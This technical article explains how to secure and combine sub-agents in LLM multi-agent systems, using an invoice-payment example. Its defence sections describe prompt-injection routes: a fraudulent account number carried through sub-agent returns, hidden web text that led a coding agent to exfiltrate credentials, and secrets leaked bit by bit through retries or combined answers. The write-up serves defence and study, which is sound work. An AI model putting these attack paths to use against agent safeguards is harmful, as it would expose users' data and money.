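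The clerk can phone the supplier, which is better than either granting or refusing the request, but only if the question put to the clerk contains the right facts. Parkinson and colleagues recommend building the question from trusted records instead of the agent's explanation, which an attacker may have shaped. It should show the old account, the new one and the phone number already on file, because the number in the email may belong to the fraudster.

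## How data is kept from crossing between sub-agents

The invoice reader has no payment tool, so a hostile email can't make it pay anyone. But the merger reads what the invoice reader returns, and the drafter acts on what the merger writes. If the return can contain free text, the email can influence all three. Willison (2023) warned in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* that the output of a model that has read untrusted content may carry the same injection, or a modified version of it, to the next model. Permission scopes don't prevent this, because they limit which tools a sub-agent can call, not what it can write.

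The reader passes on the new account number in invoice 17 simply by copying it correctly, so no hidden instruction is needed. A defence against instructions hidden in text may therefore do nothing about a false value.

The merger is harmless only as long as it can't act. If the company decided that a separate drafter was wasteful and gave the merger the payment tool, one context would combine text from strangers, confidential order records and the ability to create payments, which the company divided the task to keep apart.

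Sub-agents can also carry data out of a system. Willison describes an attack that the security company PromptArmor demonstrated on Antigravity, Google's coding tool. Hidden text on a web page led the tool to collect credentials and code from the user's workspace and send them to an outside site through a browser sub-agent.

### The three-capability rule

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that no agent should combine: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can follow an attacker's instruction to find private data and send it out. Removing any one of them prevents this. The rule is strict because a model receives its instructions and the content it reads as a single sequence of tokens, and it can't reliably tell whose instructions to follow. Willison distrusts products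 that claim to catch 95 per cent of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security.

Theft of data is not the invoice company's main worry, since a fraudulent payment can succeed without any secret leaving the company. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case by widening two of the capabilities. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
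- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate externally

If a task requires all three, it needs supervision by a person or another reliable check. An email assistant therefore has three possible designs: it reads email only from trusted senders, it has no access to private data, or it sends new messages only to trusted recipients or after a person approves the draft. An agent can also switch designs during a session, for example by browsing the web first and then losing all outside communication before it opens internal systems.

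The rule is written for a single agent. In a divided system, its result depends on whether the designer counts what arrives through returns:

| Component | Untrusted content | Private data | Can change or send something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice reader | Yes, the emails | Yes, the mailbox | No |
| Order checker | No | Yes, the order records | No |
| Merger | Through the reader's return | Through both returns | No |
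| Payment drafter | Through the merger's list | Through the merger's list | Yes, draft payments |

No component's tools give it all three properties. But if the returned results can contain free text, the drafter has all three, and the system meets the rule only through the finance clerk's approval. Meta warns that people may approve requests blindly, and that the rule doesn't cover agents' mistakes or misinformation in their answers. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) adds that an agent with all three can do harm just by following its task.

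### Returns with fixed fields

One way to keep instructions out of the merger is to make each sub-agent's answer too small to hold them. *L3M* (2026), which describes a system for running agents, gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports, which anyone can write. The agent never reads a report itself. It calls a program that starts a fresh sub-agent with no project files or network access. The sub-agent can answer only with one of three words. Even if a hostile report takes over the sub-agent completely, it can send the main agent at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information per call. This limit assumes that the call's timing and failures reveal nothing more, and that the main agent doesn't open the report.

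Willison describes a similar pattern for searching many files. Each file goes to its own sub-agent, which returns only true or false to indicate whether the file is relevant.

Most tasks need a sub-agent to return more than one word. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) lets it return whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list. A return can have several such fields, but lists of values must be short so that an attacker can't spell out a message across many entries. The model provider's structured-output feature enforces the format.

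They built three agents this way. A shopping agent receives two scores from 0 to 10 for each product review, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for its relevance, and uses the medians. A scheduling agent receives a list of time slots instead of the other person's emails. The third and most elaborate agent fixes software bugs. A sub-agent reads the bug report and returns the type of bug, file numbers and line numbers. From these, a planner that has never seen the report writes three possible repairs. A judge that has seen the report then picks one, but can return only its number.

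No injection succeeded against any of the three agents. Jacob and colleagues say the agents remained useful, but the shopping test was hard. Even without attacks or defences, the agent completed only 21.8 per cent of its tasks.

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) uses nearly the same types but requires a minimum and maximum for every number. This makes sense because a long enough number can in principle encode a sentence, though the receiving model would have to decode it. The system allows free text only after the user has seen the question, the untrusted content and the proposed answer, and approved or edited that answer.

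For the invoice reader, the fields could look like this:

| Field | Permitted values | What can still be false |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | A name from the company's list of suppliers | Someone else may have sent the invoice |
| Order number | One of the 39 open orders | The order may belong to another supplier |
| Amount | €0.01 to €10,000.00 | Any amount in this range |
| Bank account | Digits and letters in a valid format | The account may belong to a fraudster |

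None of these fields can hold the instruction "pay every open balance". But the attacker can choose any of a million values for the amount alone, which is about 20 bits. The number of bits is also a poor measure of the possible loss, since a single bit can decide whether the company pays €8,000.

The account field is the most dangerous. Many account numbers contain check digits, which catch typing errors, but a fraudster's real account has correct check digits too. Jacob and colleagues exclude false inputs of this kind from the attacks they consider. They guarantee that the merger will keep doing its own task, but for invoice 17 that task could still end in paying the fraudster.

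The company can solve this by having an ordinary program compare the account number the reader returns with the one in the order records and pass the merger only "same" or "different". Invoice 17 would come back as "different" and go to the clerk. The drafter would take every account number from the records, so neither it nor the merger would handle the number in the email. This works because the company already has a trusted value to compare with. The shopping agent has no such record of a product's quality, so enough dishonest reviews will move the median, although a single one barely does.

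### A planner that never reads the emails

Willison's Dual LLM pattern is an older design that keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. It uses two language models and an ordinary program called the controller. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools. For one invoice, the steps would be:

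1. The privileged model asks for the email. The controller fetches it and stores it as `$VAR1`.
2. The privileged model asks for the amount in `$VAR1`. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
3. The privileged model calls the payment tool with `$VAR2` as the amount. The controller inserts the actual number and runs the call.

The privileged model sees only the names of the variables, but Willison allows the controller to pass on answers from a fixed set of categories, which it can verify first.

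He also called this solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use. The protection fails if a single programming mistake lets untrusted text reach the privileged model. The user also sees text from the quarantined model and can be fooled by it.

The privileged model can't base a decision on something it can't see. As Jacob and colleagues point out, an agent that can't read a bug report has to guess what the bug is. *Twin Agent* (2026) finds a related weakness in designs where the agent writes its whole plan before reading anything untrusted, because it can't then use information it finds while carrying out the plan. If a supplier writes that invoice 12 replaces an earlier one, and the plan has no step for replacements, the company may pay both.

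*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) reverses the arrangement. Its planner reads the untrusted documents but can't run privileged tools, while a worker with those tools receives only labelled summaries or extracted fields. The planner can adapt to what it reads, but an attacker can also influence its proposals through those documents, so the protection depends on checking every proposed action.

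Poehnelt's *Triaging Gmail with Claude Subagents* describes a smaller system that works partly like Willison's variables. The orchestrator passes message identifiers to its sub-agents, and each fetches the emails it needs. The orchestrator originally passed on the full text, but Poehnelt changed this to keep its context short, even though the same email is now fetched several times. The change also means that the orchestrator doesn't load the messages. A security sub-agent, which can run only three commands, is supposed to examine each email before the others see it, but only an instruction in the orchestrator's prompt sets this order, and no software enforces it.

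### CaMeL

The Dual LLM pattern prevents an email from affecting which tool runs, but not the values passed to it. If the privileged model writes "pay `$VAR2` to the account in `$VAR3`", a fraudulent email still determines the account. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, is designed to control both. According to Willison, it is meant to carry out requests such as "Send Bob the document he requested in our last meeting" safely, even if some of the material involved contains malicious instructions.

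In CaMeL, the privileged model writes a program from the user's request before it reads any untrusted data. For the invoices, the program might be:

```
for email in read_mailbox():
    invoice = extract(email)
    order = read_order(invoice.order_number)
    create_draft(invoice.number, invoice.amount, order.account)
```

The `extract` step uses a quarantined model. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its source. A policy checks these labels before each tool call and allows or blocks it.

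*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents a similar system with a simple set of labels. A value can be untrusted (U), secret (S), both or neither, and a value computed from several others receives all their labels. In the invoice program, the amount is U because it came from an email. The account on file is S, and in a strict system it is also U because the email supplied the order number that determined which account the program looked up. If the payment tool refuses untrusted values, it blocks all 40 payments, legitimate or not.

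A usable policy therefore needs exceptions. Garby and colleagues use the term "endorsement" for an exception in which the program marks a value as trusted, in a place that anyone reviewing the program can see. The invoice company could endorse an amount after ordinary software confirms that all the invoices for an order add up to no more than the order's total.

#### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these defences on AgentDojo, which Shi and colleagues also used to test Progent. Its four simulated settings contain 97 user tasks and 629 cases that pair a task with an injection. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) lists the usual measures: the share of tasks an agent completes without an attack, the share it completes during one, and the share of attacks that succeed.

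Researchers working on other defences have recently tested CaMeL again:

| Source and test | Tasks CaMeL completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw*, all of AgentDojo | 29.9% | 0 of 629 |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

In these results, CaMeL is consistently very secure but fails most tasks. With its policies switched off, it completed 66.7 per cent of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2 and 70.8 per cent with MiMo-v2.5, so the policies nearly halved the number of tasks it completed. The size of the loss is uncertain, because the banking suite has only 16 tasks and the 95 per cent confidence interval around 37.5 per cent extends about 27 points in each direction. Some of the attacked runs also didn't finish. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that a rival system, also called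 SecureClaw, completed 60.8 per cent of the tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL, but allowed a small number of attacks. The SecureClaw researchers had adapted CaMeL's published code to fit their test.

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) casts doubt on how much a perfect score on AgentDojo still means. On a selection of the original cases, no attack succeeded even without a defence, because the underlying model was recent. On newly generated cases, 17.5 per cent of attacks succeeded without a defence and 2.5 per cent with CaMeL, whose utility was 27.5 per cent. Another defence in the same test allowed 7.5 per cent of attacks, with a utility of 90 per cent. These figures are all multiples of 2.5, so the test may have had only about 40 cases, in which case the two defences differed by two successful attacks.

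Much of CaMeL's security comes from fixing the program in advance. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 banking pairs, the planned program couldn't carry out the attack because the attack required a step that the task would never include, such as a payment in a program that only summarises transactions. There was an exception when the task was to read a file and follow its instructions. CaMeL's planner wrote a program that let the file's text choose which tool to run, and two attacks succeeded with the policies off.

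Labels matter for the other 47 pairs, but even correct labels don't stop every attack. Garby and colleagues' own agent completed 75 per cent of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2 and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks across three models. Both successful attacks targeted a task in which the agent had to make a payment described in a text file, which the attacker had replaced with a different payment request. CaMeL's developers had already encountered this case and excluded it from the attacks they aimed to stop. Invoice 17 poses the same kind of problem, because a label can record that the account number came from an email but not whether the supplier really changed banks.

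#### Gaps in the labels

CaMeL's labels can also be wrong. Garby and colleagues describe a program that should not reveal whether an account balance is high. It starts with a public variable set to "true" and changes it to "false" only if the balance is low. If the balance is high, the program never changes the variable, so CaMeL never labels it as secret. The program can then send an email that depends on the variable, and the recipient learns that the balance is high. They also found that inserting an untrusted value into longer text removed the value's untrusted label.

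Their alternative comes with a computer-checked mathematical proof that labels follow every use of a value. Another approach, in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), makes the agent write code in the programming language Scala, whose compiler rejects a program before it runs if it could send classified data somewhere forbidden. Garby and colleagues report that this system resisted the attack in all but one of 1,926 runs on AgentDojo.

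*APPA* (2026) addresses the loss of utility instead. Many systems can't label every value when it arrives, and blocking all unlabelled data would stop a lot of harmless work. APPA lets partly labelled data pass through intermediate steps and leaves the missing labels until later. Its safety depends on those labels being at least as strict as the data requires.

#### Use in practice

CaMeL appears mainly as a baseline in research papers, and public reports of companies running it are hard to find. The lack of reports is weak evidence that no company runs it, since its code is available and companies rarely describe their defences in detail. The simpler designs have had more visible influence. ConductorOne's *Splitting AI Agents to Contain Prompt Injection*, a vendor's description of its own product, says that the company extended the Dual LLM pattern to several agents with different clearance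 levels, which approve or deny access requests. The three-capability rule has also entered general advice. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* summarises guidance that includes the rule, written by security specialists at Amazon Web Services and the SANS Institute, a training organisation.

### Secrets that appear when returns are joined

Data can reach someone who shouldn't have it even when every sub-agent returns only what it is allowed to. Suppose the company keeps its negotiated unit prices secret. The order checker is allowed to report that an order's total is €9,600, and a warehouse agent is allowed to report that the order was for 400 units. Neither report contains the unit price, but anyone who receives both can work out that it is €24.

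Labels don't catch this automatically. A result inherits only the labels of its inputs, so if neither the total nor the quantity is labeled secret, a value computed from them won't be either. Someone has to notice in advance that the two together are more sensitive than either alone.

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested whether agents can notice for themselves when harmless answers combine to reveal something sensitive. They built 119 scenarios in which several agents each held a table of harmless data, such as customer names or purchases, and a questioning agent running on Qwen3-32B asked them for one piece at a time. In some scenarios the combined answers revealed something sensitive, such as a named person's likely health problem, and in others something harmless. The results table shows the percentage of sensitive scenarios in which the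 questioner failed to learn the secret, followed by the percentage of harmless ones in which it got its answer.

| What the answering agents did | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoned step by step | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| Also had a list of sensitive combinations and past queries | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
| Also estimated what the questioner knew and wanted | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
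| Voted several times alone | 97.1 / 57.4 | 92.7 / 61.0 | 81.1 / 65.6 |
| Voted together and shared their query histories | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

In both voting methods, a single vote was enough to block a request. Patil and colleagues conclude that voting together gives the best balance, but on their own combined measure it did best only for Gemini. Repeated voting by one agent did slightly better for Qwen, and the list with past queries did slightly better for GPT-5. They also counted how often a system both blocked a sensitive request and answered the matching harmless one. The best defence did so in only 61.8 per cent of pairs.

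The blocking rates may be lower than they would be against a real attacker, because the questioner was given a correct plan for extracting each secret and an attacker would have to work one out. The scenarios are also synthetic, and a language model judged the results. Still, the study shows a drawback of isolation: an agent that can't see what its peers have disclosed can't tell that its own answer completes the secret. The collaborative defence works by having agents share this information. In the invoice system, an ordinary program could instead record which fields each recipient has received and refuse to send the last field of a forbidden set.

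The company could also give the merger less to combine. Instead of the order checker returning the total, a program could compare it with the invoice and return only "matches" or "doesn't match". Such answers still leak information slowly. If the program answered "too high" or "too low", an agent with unlimited questions could find one amount among a million in about 20 questions by halving the range each time. Garby and colleagues found a similar leak in CaMeL. Whether a policy blocked a program can reveal one bit about a secret, and CaMeL retries failed programs in a loop that its labels don't cover, so an attacker could extract the whole secret bit by bit. Limiting the number of questions or retries is therefore part of the protection.

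*PlanTwin* (2026) argues that restricting the format of tool calls is not enough to protect confidential data, because a tool server can still return whatever raw data it holds. It instead limits what the planning model sees. Help Net Security summarises similar guidance, which recommends running each query with the user's own permissions and filtering the results before they enter the model's context. If these limits keep a value from reaching the merger, the merger can't reveal it.

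### Adding up permissions across agents

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* proposes a way to find dangerous combinations from a system's configuration, before anything runs. It draws a graph with an arrow from one agent to another if the first can influence the second, either because it writes something that the second reads or because the two can communicate directly. Direct communication counts in both directions, since a sub-agent can influence the agent that started it through its return. An agent's "effective autonomy" is then

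*E*(*U*) = all actions of *U* and of every agent that *U* can reach along the arrows

For the invoice reader, this could include creating draft payments as well as reading the mailbox. Under the theory, three patterns are warning signs. An agent that approves access may influence the agent that receives it. An agent that requests access may influence its approver, for example by writing the evidence that the approver reads. The actions within an agent's reach may also span areas that company policy keeps apart.

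Not every contact produces an arrow. Each pair of actions receives a score for how far apart they are in the organisation:

*d* = *F* / 2^(2*D* + 1)

*D* is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and *F* ranges from 1 to 2 depending on how sensitive the resources are. The highest score among the relevant pairs must reach a threshold the company sets. In the paper's worked example, the smallest unit containing both Finance and Engineering is one level below the top. This gives a score of 1.75 / 8, or about 0.219, which is also the threshold in the example.

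These choices matter a great deal in the invoice system. If the mailbox, order records and payment system all belong to Finance, two levels below the top, their score is at most 2 / 32, or 0.0625. At the example's threshold, the graph would have no arrows, even though a fraudulent email can reach a draft payment. Because the merger has no tools, it has no actions to score and can't connect the reader to the drafter unless someone lists the returns as resources that it reads and writes.

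A lower threshold would reveal the path, but the theory doesn't represent what a return contains, so the arrows would look the same whether the reader returned a page of free text or the single word "different". The paper tests the theory only on an invented company. It could help the invoice company list the agents that might influence the drafter, but someone would still have to examine each return on that path and decide which of its values an outsider can choose.

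## Ways of combining partial results

The invoice merger receives 40 entries from the reader and 39 from the checker. Each list contains facts that the other lacks, so the merger has to fit different parts together. If three readers had instead read the same invoice and reported €1,250, €1,250 and €125,000, the merger would have to choose among several attempts at one task. People call both "aggregation", but the two jobs need different methods. Adding sub-agents makes choosing among attempts more reliable and fitting parts together less reliable.

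Suppose each sub-agent is right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. If three attempt the same task, a majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

If three sub-agents do different parts and the result needs every part, only the first term counts.

| Sub-agents | Majority right (same task) | All right (different parts) |
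|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 51.2% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 32.8% |

A system can both divide a task and use voting, for example by having three sub-agents attempt each of five parts and vote on the result. If each vote is right 89.6 per cent of the time, the whole is right 0.896⁵ = 57.7 per cent of the time, and the system uses 15 sub-agents. Without voting, each of five sub-agents would have to be right 97.9 per cent of the time for the whole to be right 90 per cent of the time. Long lists require even higher accuracy. A sub-agent that reads 99 per cent of invoices correctly has only a 67 per cent chance of reading all 40 correctly, although one wrong entry needn't affect the other 39 payments.

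The voting figures also depend on each sub-agent being right more than half the time. On a question with two possible answers, if three sub-agents are each right 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right only 35.2 per cent of the time. The figures assume that sub-agents make mistakes independently, but those that share a model or a source often make the same mistake.

### Joining records on a key

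A join combines two lists by matching a key, a value that appears in both. For the invoices, the key is the order number, and the merger puts entries from the two lists with the same order number in one row. This works if the key is correct and the designer knows how many entries can share it.

Invoices 31 and 32 are both for the €10,000 order. Each of the other 38 orders has one invoice, as a designer might reasonably expect.

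| Matching rule | Invoice 31 | Invoice 32 | Listed for payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each invoice must equal the order's total | Rejected | Rejected | €0 |
| Each order can match only one invoice | €6,000 | No order left | €6,000 |
| Pay the order's total for every match | €10,000 | €10,000 | €20,000 |
| Group by order, then compare the sum | €6,000 | €4,000 | €10,000 |

The last rule gives the right result. In full, the join has five steps:

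1. Remove repeated copies of the same invoice.
2. Group the remaining invoices by order number, which gives 39 groups.
3. Attach the order record to each group.
4. Check that the invoices plus any amount already paid don't exceed the order's total, that the bank account matches the one on file, and that the supplier isn't on hold.
5. Write one row per invoice, marked "pay", "ask the clerk" or "held".

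The first step matters because the sum doesn't catch every duplicate. If the supplier sent invoice 32 twice and invoice 31 hadn't arrived yet, the two copies would add up to €8,000, which is within the order's total. To recognise the copies, the merger also needs the reader to extract the supplier's own invoice number.

The result is 38 rows to pay, invoice 17 for the clerk and invoice 23 on hold, for a total of 40. The total is worth checking because the most common type of join drops any entry with no match in the other list, so an invoice with a mistyped order number would disappear without an error.

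An ordinary program can do the whole join and, unlike a language model, it can't follow an instruction hidden in an email. A model is useful when the key is missing, for example if a supplier describes the goods but leaves out the order number. The model can suggest a match, and the program can still check the supplier and the amount.

### Filling a schema and merging code

Sometimes each sub-agent supplies different fields of one record. The merger starts with an empty schema and a rule for which sub-agent fills each field. It copies in the values, checks their types, and outputs either a complete record or a list of missing fields. For a draft payment, the amount comes from the reader and the bank account from the checker. If both could fill the account field, whichever wrote last would decide where the money went. The method assumes that each field has one reliable owner and that fields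 which are correct separately are also correct together. The second assumption fails if, for example, the amount is in dollars but the currency field contains "euro", even though both values have the right type.

Code is harder to combine because sub-agents edit the same code. A three-way merge compares two edited copies with the original. If a passage was edited in only one copy, the merge program keeps that edit. If it was edited differently in each, the program reports a conflict for someone to resolve. Whoever is merging then runs the tests on the combined version.

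Merge programs automatically combine edits to different lines, but those edits often affect each other. Suppose one sub-agent changes a function to return an order's total in cents instead of euros, and updates every place that uses it. Another sub-agent, working from the original version, adds a payment screen that calls the function and displays its result as euros. The edits don't overlap, so they merge without a conflict, and the new screen shows €1,250 as €125,000. Each sub-agent's tests pass on its own copy of the code. A test can catch the mistake only if it runs on the combined version and covers the new screen.

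### Having a model write the synthesis

When sub-agents return prose, a model usually has to combine their results. It receives the original question and all the results, and writes one answer. This is the most flexible method and the hardest to check, because it relies on the model to detect contradictions and keep the qualifications and constraints that matter.

Long results from sub-agents may need shortening before they are combined. *MOC* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares messages by converting each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A small model combines very similar messages, and the system keeps the version closest to the originals. In a test with 20 agents, this reduced the input from 1.37 million tokens to 1.25 million. The method would work poorly for invoices 31 and 32, which have the same supplier, order number and layout. A similarity test could easily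 treat them as duplicates, even though the amounts differ and that is the only difference that matters.

*HTN-Orchestrate* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives synthesis more structure. A planner divides a question into a tree of subtasks. Each subtask at the end of a branch has its own orchestrator, which sends out researchers and verifiers. A researcher lists the candidate answers and marks each requirement as supported, contradicted or unresolved. A synthesis step combines these reports into a result for the subtask. Further steps combine results up the tree, and each parent waits until all its children have finished. The last step, at the top of the tree, checks that the answer includes everything the question requires.

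A subtask can finish without succeeding, so each synthesis is labelled "resolved" if evidence supports the complete answer, or "exhausted_unresolved" if a decisive fact is still missing and the agents have run out of ways to look for it. Partial findings go to the parent with the label, so the parent can tell a failed search from a finding that nothing exists.

If the whole question remains unresolved, a recovery step extracts the facts worth keeping, and the planner builds a new tree from them. Each fact must include a verbatim quotation and cite its source. Deng and colleagues describe this requirement only for recovery, not for ordinary synthesis. In one example, the agents had to find a 24-song list on a music blog. The first tree missed the post but left a record of candidate albums and rejected posts, and the second tree found the list. A version of the system that couldn't rebuild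 the tree gave the wrong song.

On BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find on the web, the system answered 89.7 per cent correctly. A team with a single main agent scored 87.3 per cent and an agent working alone 73.9 per cent, all with the same underlying model. It's unclear how much the synthesis contributed, because Deng and colleagues didn't test the system without its labels or quotations. They removed three other components one at a time, and each time the system got three to five fewer answers right out of 200, which could be chance.

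The labels also depend on a model's judgement. The full system got 16 questions wrong in the 200-question sample, and only eight of these led to a new tree. Unless the agents ran out of time on the other eight, the system had marked those wrong answers as resolved.

### Voting and ORCH

Voting is the simplest way to choose among attempts. The merger counts identical answers and returns the most common one. Voting needs answers short enough to compare and a rule for ties, and it relies on correct answers agreeing more often than wrong ones. Wrong answers to an open question tend to differ from one another, so voting can help even when each attempt is usually wrong. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Lee, Yen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the small model GLM-4.7-Flash answered 27.4 per cent of a sample of BrowseComp questions correctly in one attempt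 and 32.7 per cent by majority vote over eight attempts.

*ORCH* (Zhou and Chan, 2026) replaces the vote with a model that reads the reasoning behind each answer. The system handles multiple-choice questions and arithmetic problems. It mixes the two jobs of merging. A dispatcher model writes three sub-questions about the problem, such as which options can be ruled out. Three models from different companies each receive the full problem and one sub-question, and write an analysis of about 500 words. A merging model then reads all three analyses, labelled by source, and gives one final answer, which can be one that none of the three models proposed. If one of the three fails, the merging model works with the remaining analyses.

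Zhou and Chan call this procedure deterministic because fixed rules govern the assignment of work, the order of steps and the tie-breaks, and the models run at temperature 0, which minimises randomness. Fixed rules make the procedure repeatable unless a provider changes its models, but the merger is still a language model and can give the same wrong answer every time.

| Test (300 questions each) | Best single model | Majority vote | ORCH |
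|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, four options | 76.7% | 74.0% | 81.3% |
| MMLU-Pro, ten options | 55.7% | 50.7% | 73.3% |
| GSM8K, school arithmetic | 44.0% | 39.7% | 94.0% |

Voting did worse than the best single model on every test, because two weaker models can outvote a stronger one. ORCH did much better than both, although its lead over the best model on MMLU wasn't statistically significant. It cost about three times as much as the vote and took 11 to 18 seconds per question instead of three.

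These results probably overstate the value of merging. The voting agents returned only an answer, in about a second each, while ORCH's agents wrote out their reasoning. This difference alone could explain much of the gain in arithmetic, where working through the steps matters most. A fairer baseline would be a vote among the provisional answers that end ORCH's three analyses. The models (GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-chat and Grok-2) are also old.

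### Selection by a judge

In selection, a judge scores several attempts and returns the best one unchanged. The judge can be a model or a program, such as a set of tests that each proposed software fix must pass. Selection assumes that recognising a good answer is easier than producing one, and that at least one attempt is good enough to use as it stands.

If three independent attempts are each right 80 per cent of the time, a majority vote is right 89.6 per cent of the time. A perfect judge would be right 99.2 per cent of the time, because it needs only one right attempt. Real attempts leave less room for improvement. Given GLM-4.7-Flash's success rate on BrowseComp, eight independent attempts would include a right answer 92 per cent of the time, but Lee and colleagues found one for only 59 per cent of questions, because every attempt fails on the hardest questions.

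### An aggregator that searches the attempts

A judge that sees only final answers can't tell which one rests on good evidence, and the full logs of eight attempts are too long to fit in one context. AggAgent, the system that Lee and colleagues propose, therefore treats the logs as something to search. The aggregator starts with the question and a few statistics about each attempt, such as its length and the tools it used. It then has four tools:

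- `get_solution` returns the final answers.
- `search_trajectory` finds the steps in one log that best match some keywords.
- `get_segment` returns a range of steps in full.
- `finish` submits an answer and the reason for it.

Typically, the aggregator compares the eight answers to find where they disagree and searches the logs for evidence on those points. It then writes a new answer, which can combine material from several attempts. The method assumes that the decisive evidence is in at least one log and that the aggregator will understand it when it finds it.

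Lee and colleagues tested three models on six benchmarks, with the same model making the attempts and combining them. AggAgent had the highest average score for all three. Its lead over the next best method, a model that reads only the eight final answers, was 5.3, 3.1 and 2.4 percentage points. The results for MiniMax-M2.5, the strongest of the three, show where it helps:

| Method | BrowseComp | HLE | DeepSearchQA | HealthBench-Hard |
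|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 50.2 | 45.7 | 54.4 | 9.7 |
| Majority vote | 60.7 | 53.5 | – | – |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 66.7 | 57.4 | – | – |
| Most confident attempt | 70.7 | 58.1 | 64.0 | 8.8 |
| Model reads the final answers | 70.7 | 54.2 | 62.0 | 21.8 |
| Model reads a summary of each log | 70.0 | 58.1 | 61.3 | 16.9 |
| AggAgent | 71.3 | 60.0 | 65.3 | 24.5 |
| Best of the eight attempts | 73.3 | 72.3 | 82.7 | 39.0 |

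HLE consists of expert-level academic questions. DeepSearchQA asks for a complete set of answers, and HealthBench-Hard scores long medical answers against a list of criteria, so voting doesn't apply to either.

On BrowseComp, AggAgent gets one more question in 150 right than the method of taking the most confident attempt. Its advantage is much larger for long answers, where each attempt may get different points right. In a separate test, Lee and colleagues made the aggregator select one attempt instead of writing a new answer. This worked nearly as well for some factual questions but much worse for long reports.

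In some reported cases, AggAgent also built a right answer from attempts that were all wrong. This seems uncommon. With GLM-4.7-Flash making the attempts and MiniMax-M2.5 combining them, AggAgent scored 72.7 per cent on BrowseComp-Plus, while 72.0 per cent of questions had at least one right attempt, a difference of one question.

Aggregation added 5.7 per cent to the cost of the eight attempts, while summarising every log first added 41 per cent. The attempts are the main expense, and together they cost about eight times as much as one agent working alone.

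#### Why the aggregator fails

Lee and colleagues examined the questions on which at least one of MiniMax-M2.5's attempts was right but AggAgent's answer was wrong. They report 45 such failures on DeepSearchQA, but their percentages and scores fit 26. With that correction, there were 50 failures across four benchmarks:

| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| Found the right evidence but misread or ignored it | 30 |
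| Had correct pieces but didn't combine them properly | 9 |
| Believed a plausible wrong attempt | 6 |
| Didn't find the decisive part of the log | 5 |

Better search could therefore fix only about a tenth of these failures. This fits another of their results, that replacing keyword search with two other methods made little difference. The categories come from manual labels for one model, and people may disagree about whether an error is a misreading or a judgement call, but the gap between 30 and 5 is wide.

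### Weighting returns by confidence

In a plain vote, every sub-agent counts equally. If the merger knows how reliable each one is, it can do better. For independent sub-agents and two equally likely answers, the best weight for a sub-agent that is right with probability *p* is

*w* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A sub-agent that is right 95 per cent of the time has a weight of 2.94. Two that are right 70 per cent of the time have weights of 0.85 each, or 1.69 together, so the first should prevail when both others disagree with it, and it will be right in about 78 per cent of those cases. But if it claims to be right 95 per cent of the time and is really no better than the others, they will be right in 70 per cent of those cases, and the weighting will still favour the first.

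*p* usually comes from the sub-agent's own stated confidence. Lee and colleagues found that on BrowseComp, the models were clearly more confident when they were right. Stated confidence was less informative on HLE and DeepSearchQA, and it had almost no relation to quality on the long-answer benchmarks. This explains why the most confident attempt did so well on BrowseComp but slightly worse than an average attempt on HealthBench-Hard.

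A track record is an alternative to self-reported confidence. Zhou and Chan tested a router that keeps a running average for each agent,

*A*(new) = *α* × latest result + (1 − *α*) × *A*(old)

where *α* determines how quickly old results lose influence. The router uses these averages of accuracy, speed, cost and stability to decide which model divides the question and which one merges the analyses. Accuracy rose from 73.3 to 75.3 per cent on MMLU-Pro and from 81.3 to 82.0 per cent on MMLU, and neither gain was statistically significant. The router also has to learn the right answer after each question, which is easy in a benchmark and often impossible in real work.

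Neither kind of weight would help with invoice 17, because both measure how accurately the reader copies an account number, not whose account it is.

### Training the merge step

Most of the merge steps described here use an ordinary model with a prompt. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys methods that train teams of agents by rewarding good results, and discusses two that train the merge step. M-GRPO trains a main agent to continue its work from sub-agents' summaries, and gives the main agent and the sub-agents separate training signals. Context-Folding makes merging an action the agent chooses, and adjusts the reward for each branch of the work by about 0.2 depending on whether the branch stayed on its subtask.

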